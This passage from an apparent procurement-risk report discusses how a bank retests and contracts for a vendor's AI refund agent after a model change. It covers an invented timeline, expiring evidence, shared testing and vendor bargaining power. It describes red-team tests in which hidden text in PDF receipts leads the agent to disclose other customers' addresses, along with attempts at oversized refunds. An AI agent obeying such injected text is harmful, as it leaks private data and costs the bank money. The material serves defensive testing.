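| Threat | Researchers publish a new attack | The new attack, within days |

AIUC prefers targeted retesting where the vendor can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. This works for a new data source but not for a new model, which could change how the agent handles everything it reads. Ten small edits to the agent's instructions might also each pass a short test and together produce an agent that nobody has fully tested, so the bank could require the full test plan after every fifth edit.

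A new permission can require a stricter pass mark even if the tests find no new weakness. When the threshold rises from £100 to £500, the same attack success rate can cost the bank five times as much.

Evidence should also expire even if the product hasn't changed, because attackers improve, as Gray Swan's stronger version of Shade showed. AIUC suggests recording each system's status, such as approved, restricted, suspended or due for reassessment. The bank could have the status change automatically to "due for reassessment" on the expiry date, so that someone has to decide whether to keep using the agent.

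### A model update from notice to approval

Suppose the developer retires the model under the refund agent three months after the vendor repaired Finding 3. The dates and results are invented.

| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 January | The developer announces that it will retire the model on 12 March |
| 18 January | The vendor passes on the notice and names the successor. The bank books the testers |
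| 1 February | The vendor provides a test copy with the new model, while the old one continues to serve customers |
| 1–12 February | Testers replay the 11 successful attacks from Finding 3, make 300 attempts at each critical harm and run the 500 genuine requests |
| 15 February | The testers report no refunds above £100, but four disclosures of another customer's address, all through hidden text in PDF receipts |
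| 19 February | The vendor changes the agent's login so that it can open only the record of the customer in the chat |
| 22–26 February | The four attacks and 300 new attempts at disclosure all fail. The agent handles 493 of 500 genuine requests correctly |
| 3 March | The bank approves the new version and moves a tenth of its customers to it |
| 12 March | The developer retires the old model, after the bank has moved everyone else |

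The vendor can show that the payment system's code and settings have not changed, so the bank can keep its evidence that the system rejects large refunds. The testers still try to obtain a large refund, because the new model might bypass the payment system in a way the old model never tried.

The repair changes what the agent can open, so it would be hard to defeat by rewording the attack. It could also break genuine requests, such as one from a customer with a joint account, so the testers rerun the genuine requests.

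The head of payments had accepted the risk of undeserved refunds of up to £100 per order until 31 March, based on the old model's behaviour. If the new model pays such refunds twice as often, the head of payments has to accept the larger loss or lower the limit before the bank approves the update.

The process took 30 days from the first day of testing to approval, exactly GSA's minimum for a major version. A 15-day period would have ended on 16 February, three days before the repair. If the retest had failed, the bank would have had only two weeks before the old model was no longer available. The contract should therefore allow the agent to run without its refund tool, drafting refunds for staff to pay, until the tests are complete. It should also require the vendor to pay for tests caused by its own changes and the bank to pay for tests caused by changes the bank requests.

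### What a weak buyer can do

A medium-sized bank may get few of these terms. GFMA told the FSB that financial firms may lack bargaining power with AI providers and may find it hard to switch systems, so regulators shouldn't assume that contracts can solve the problem.

Buyers can gain some power by acting together. Besides joining pooled audits, banks that use the same agent can share a test. If six banks split the forty working days in the test plan, each pays for fewer than seven. Each could then add five days to test its own configuration, for a total of about twelve. The shared report would have to list the settings tested, because a bank with looser limits can't rely on results from tighter ones.

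A bank can also learn a lot without access to the model. Testers can assume that an attacker fully controls the agent, and send the payment system the requests a hijacked agent would send. They might ask for a £5,000 refund, or for 50 refunds of £99 on one order. If the bank owns the payment system, it doesn't need the vendor or the developer to agree. The test shows how much a hijacking would cost, but not how easily someone could hijack the agent.

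Narrower permissions reduce the need for evidence. If the payment system caps the agent's total refunds at £500 a day, the bank can't lose more than that per day through refunds, even if every attack succeeds. A similar cap doesn't work for private data, because a single disclosure may be serious, but the bank can restrict the agent to the record of the customer in the chat, as in the worked example.

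If the vendor refuses both the evidence and the limits, the bank shouldn't buy the agent. The bank also needs a way to end the contract. In *Banks urged to track vendor AI use, before it’s too late*, Jeannie Pumphrey, a veteran risk manager, calls contract terms and exit plans crucial safeguards.

### What buyers obtain, and what it costs small vendors

The negotiations over GSA's clause show how much a very large buyer can get. An early draft gave the government a licence to use a contractor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose". Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June version dropped that licence and let contractors leave trade secrets out of their documentation. After more than 75 further comments, the government secured the right to suspend a model at any time, but only a promise of "reasonable efforts" to provide access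 to its successor. Private banks will probably get less. GFMA asked the FSB to encourage providers to disclose material model changes promptly, which suggests that GFMA's members can't yet count on timely notice.

BSA, a software industry association, asked GSA not to impose duties that model providers could not carry out. The Professional Services Council, or PSC (2026), which represents government contractors, called it unworkable to require vendors to pass terms on to the developers of open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model, so its developer may have no contract with the vendor and may not know that the vendor's product exists. GSA's final clause requires vendors to pass terms on only to subcontractors that handle government data. That limit is reasonable for data protection, but it means a buyer can't expect red-team evidence from an open-weight developer and has to get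 more from the vendor.

PSC also warned that the burden of compliance could be disproportionate. If a test costs £1,000 per working day, or £40,000 for the full plan, that is 2% of a £2 million contract but 80% of a £50,000 one. A large vendor can also show one report to hundreds of customers, while a start-up may have to pay for its first report before it has any customers. If every bank demanded the full package for every product, small vendors with safe, simple tools would lose business to large ones that could afford it.

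The bank can avoid much of this by demanding less for low-risk products, paying for the first test itself and accepting a recent report that another buyer commissioned. It should also ask for evidence about the product before it asks for certificates about the company. A small vendor whose agent has one tool and a £50 limit may be cheaper to test than a large vendor's general-purpose agent.

Bargaining power can also make the same demands unfair. If the bank insists on a full report from the start-up but waives it for a famous supplier that refuses, the strict terms apply only to companies too weak to resist them. The bank should set one minimum standard of evidence for each level of harm and treat missing evidence the same way for every vendor. A large vendor that won't allow testing should get the same narrow permissions as an unknown one.
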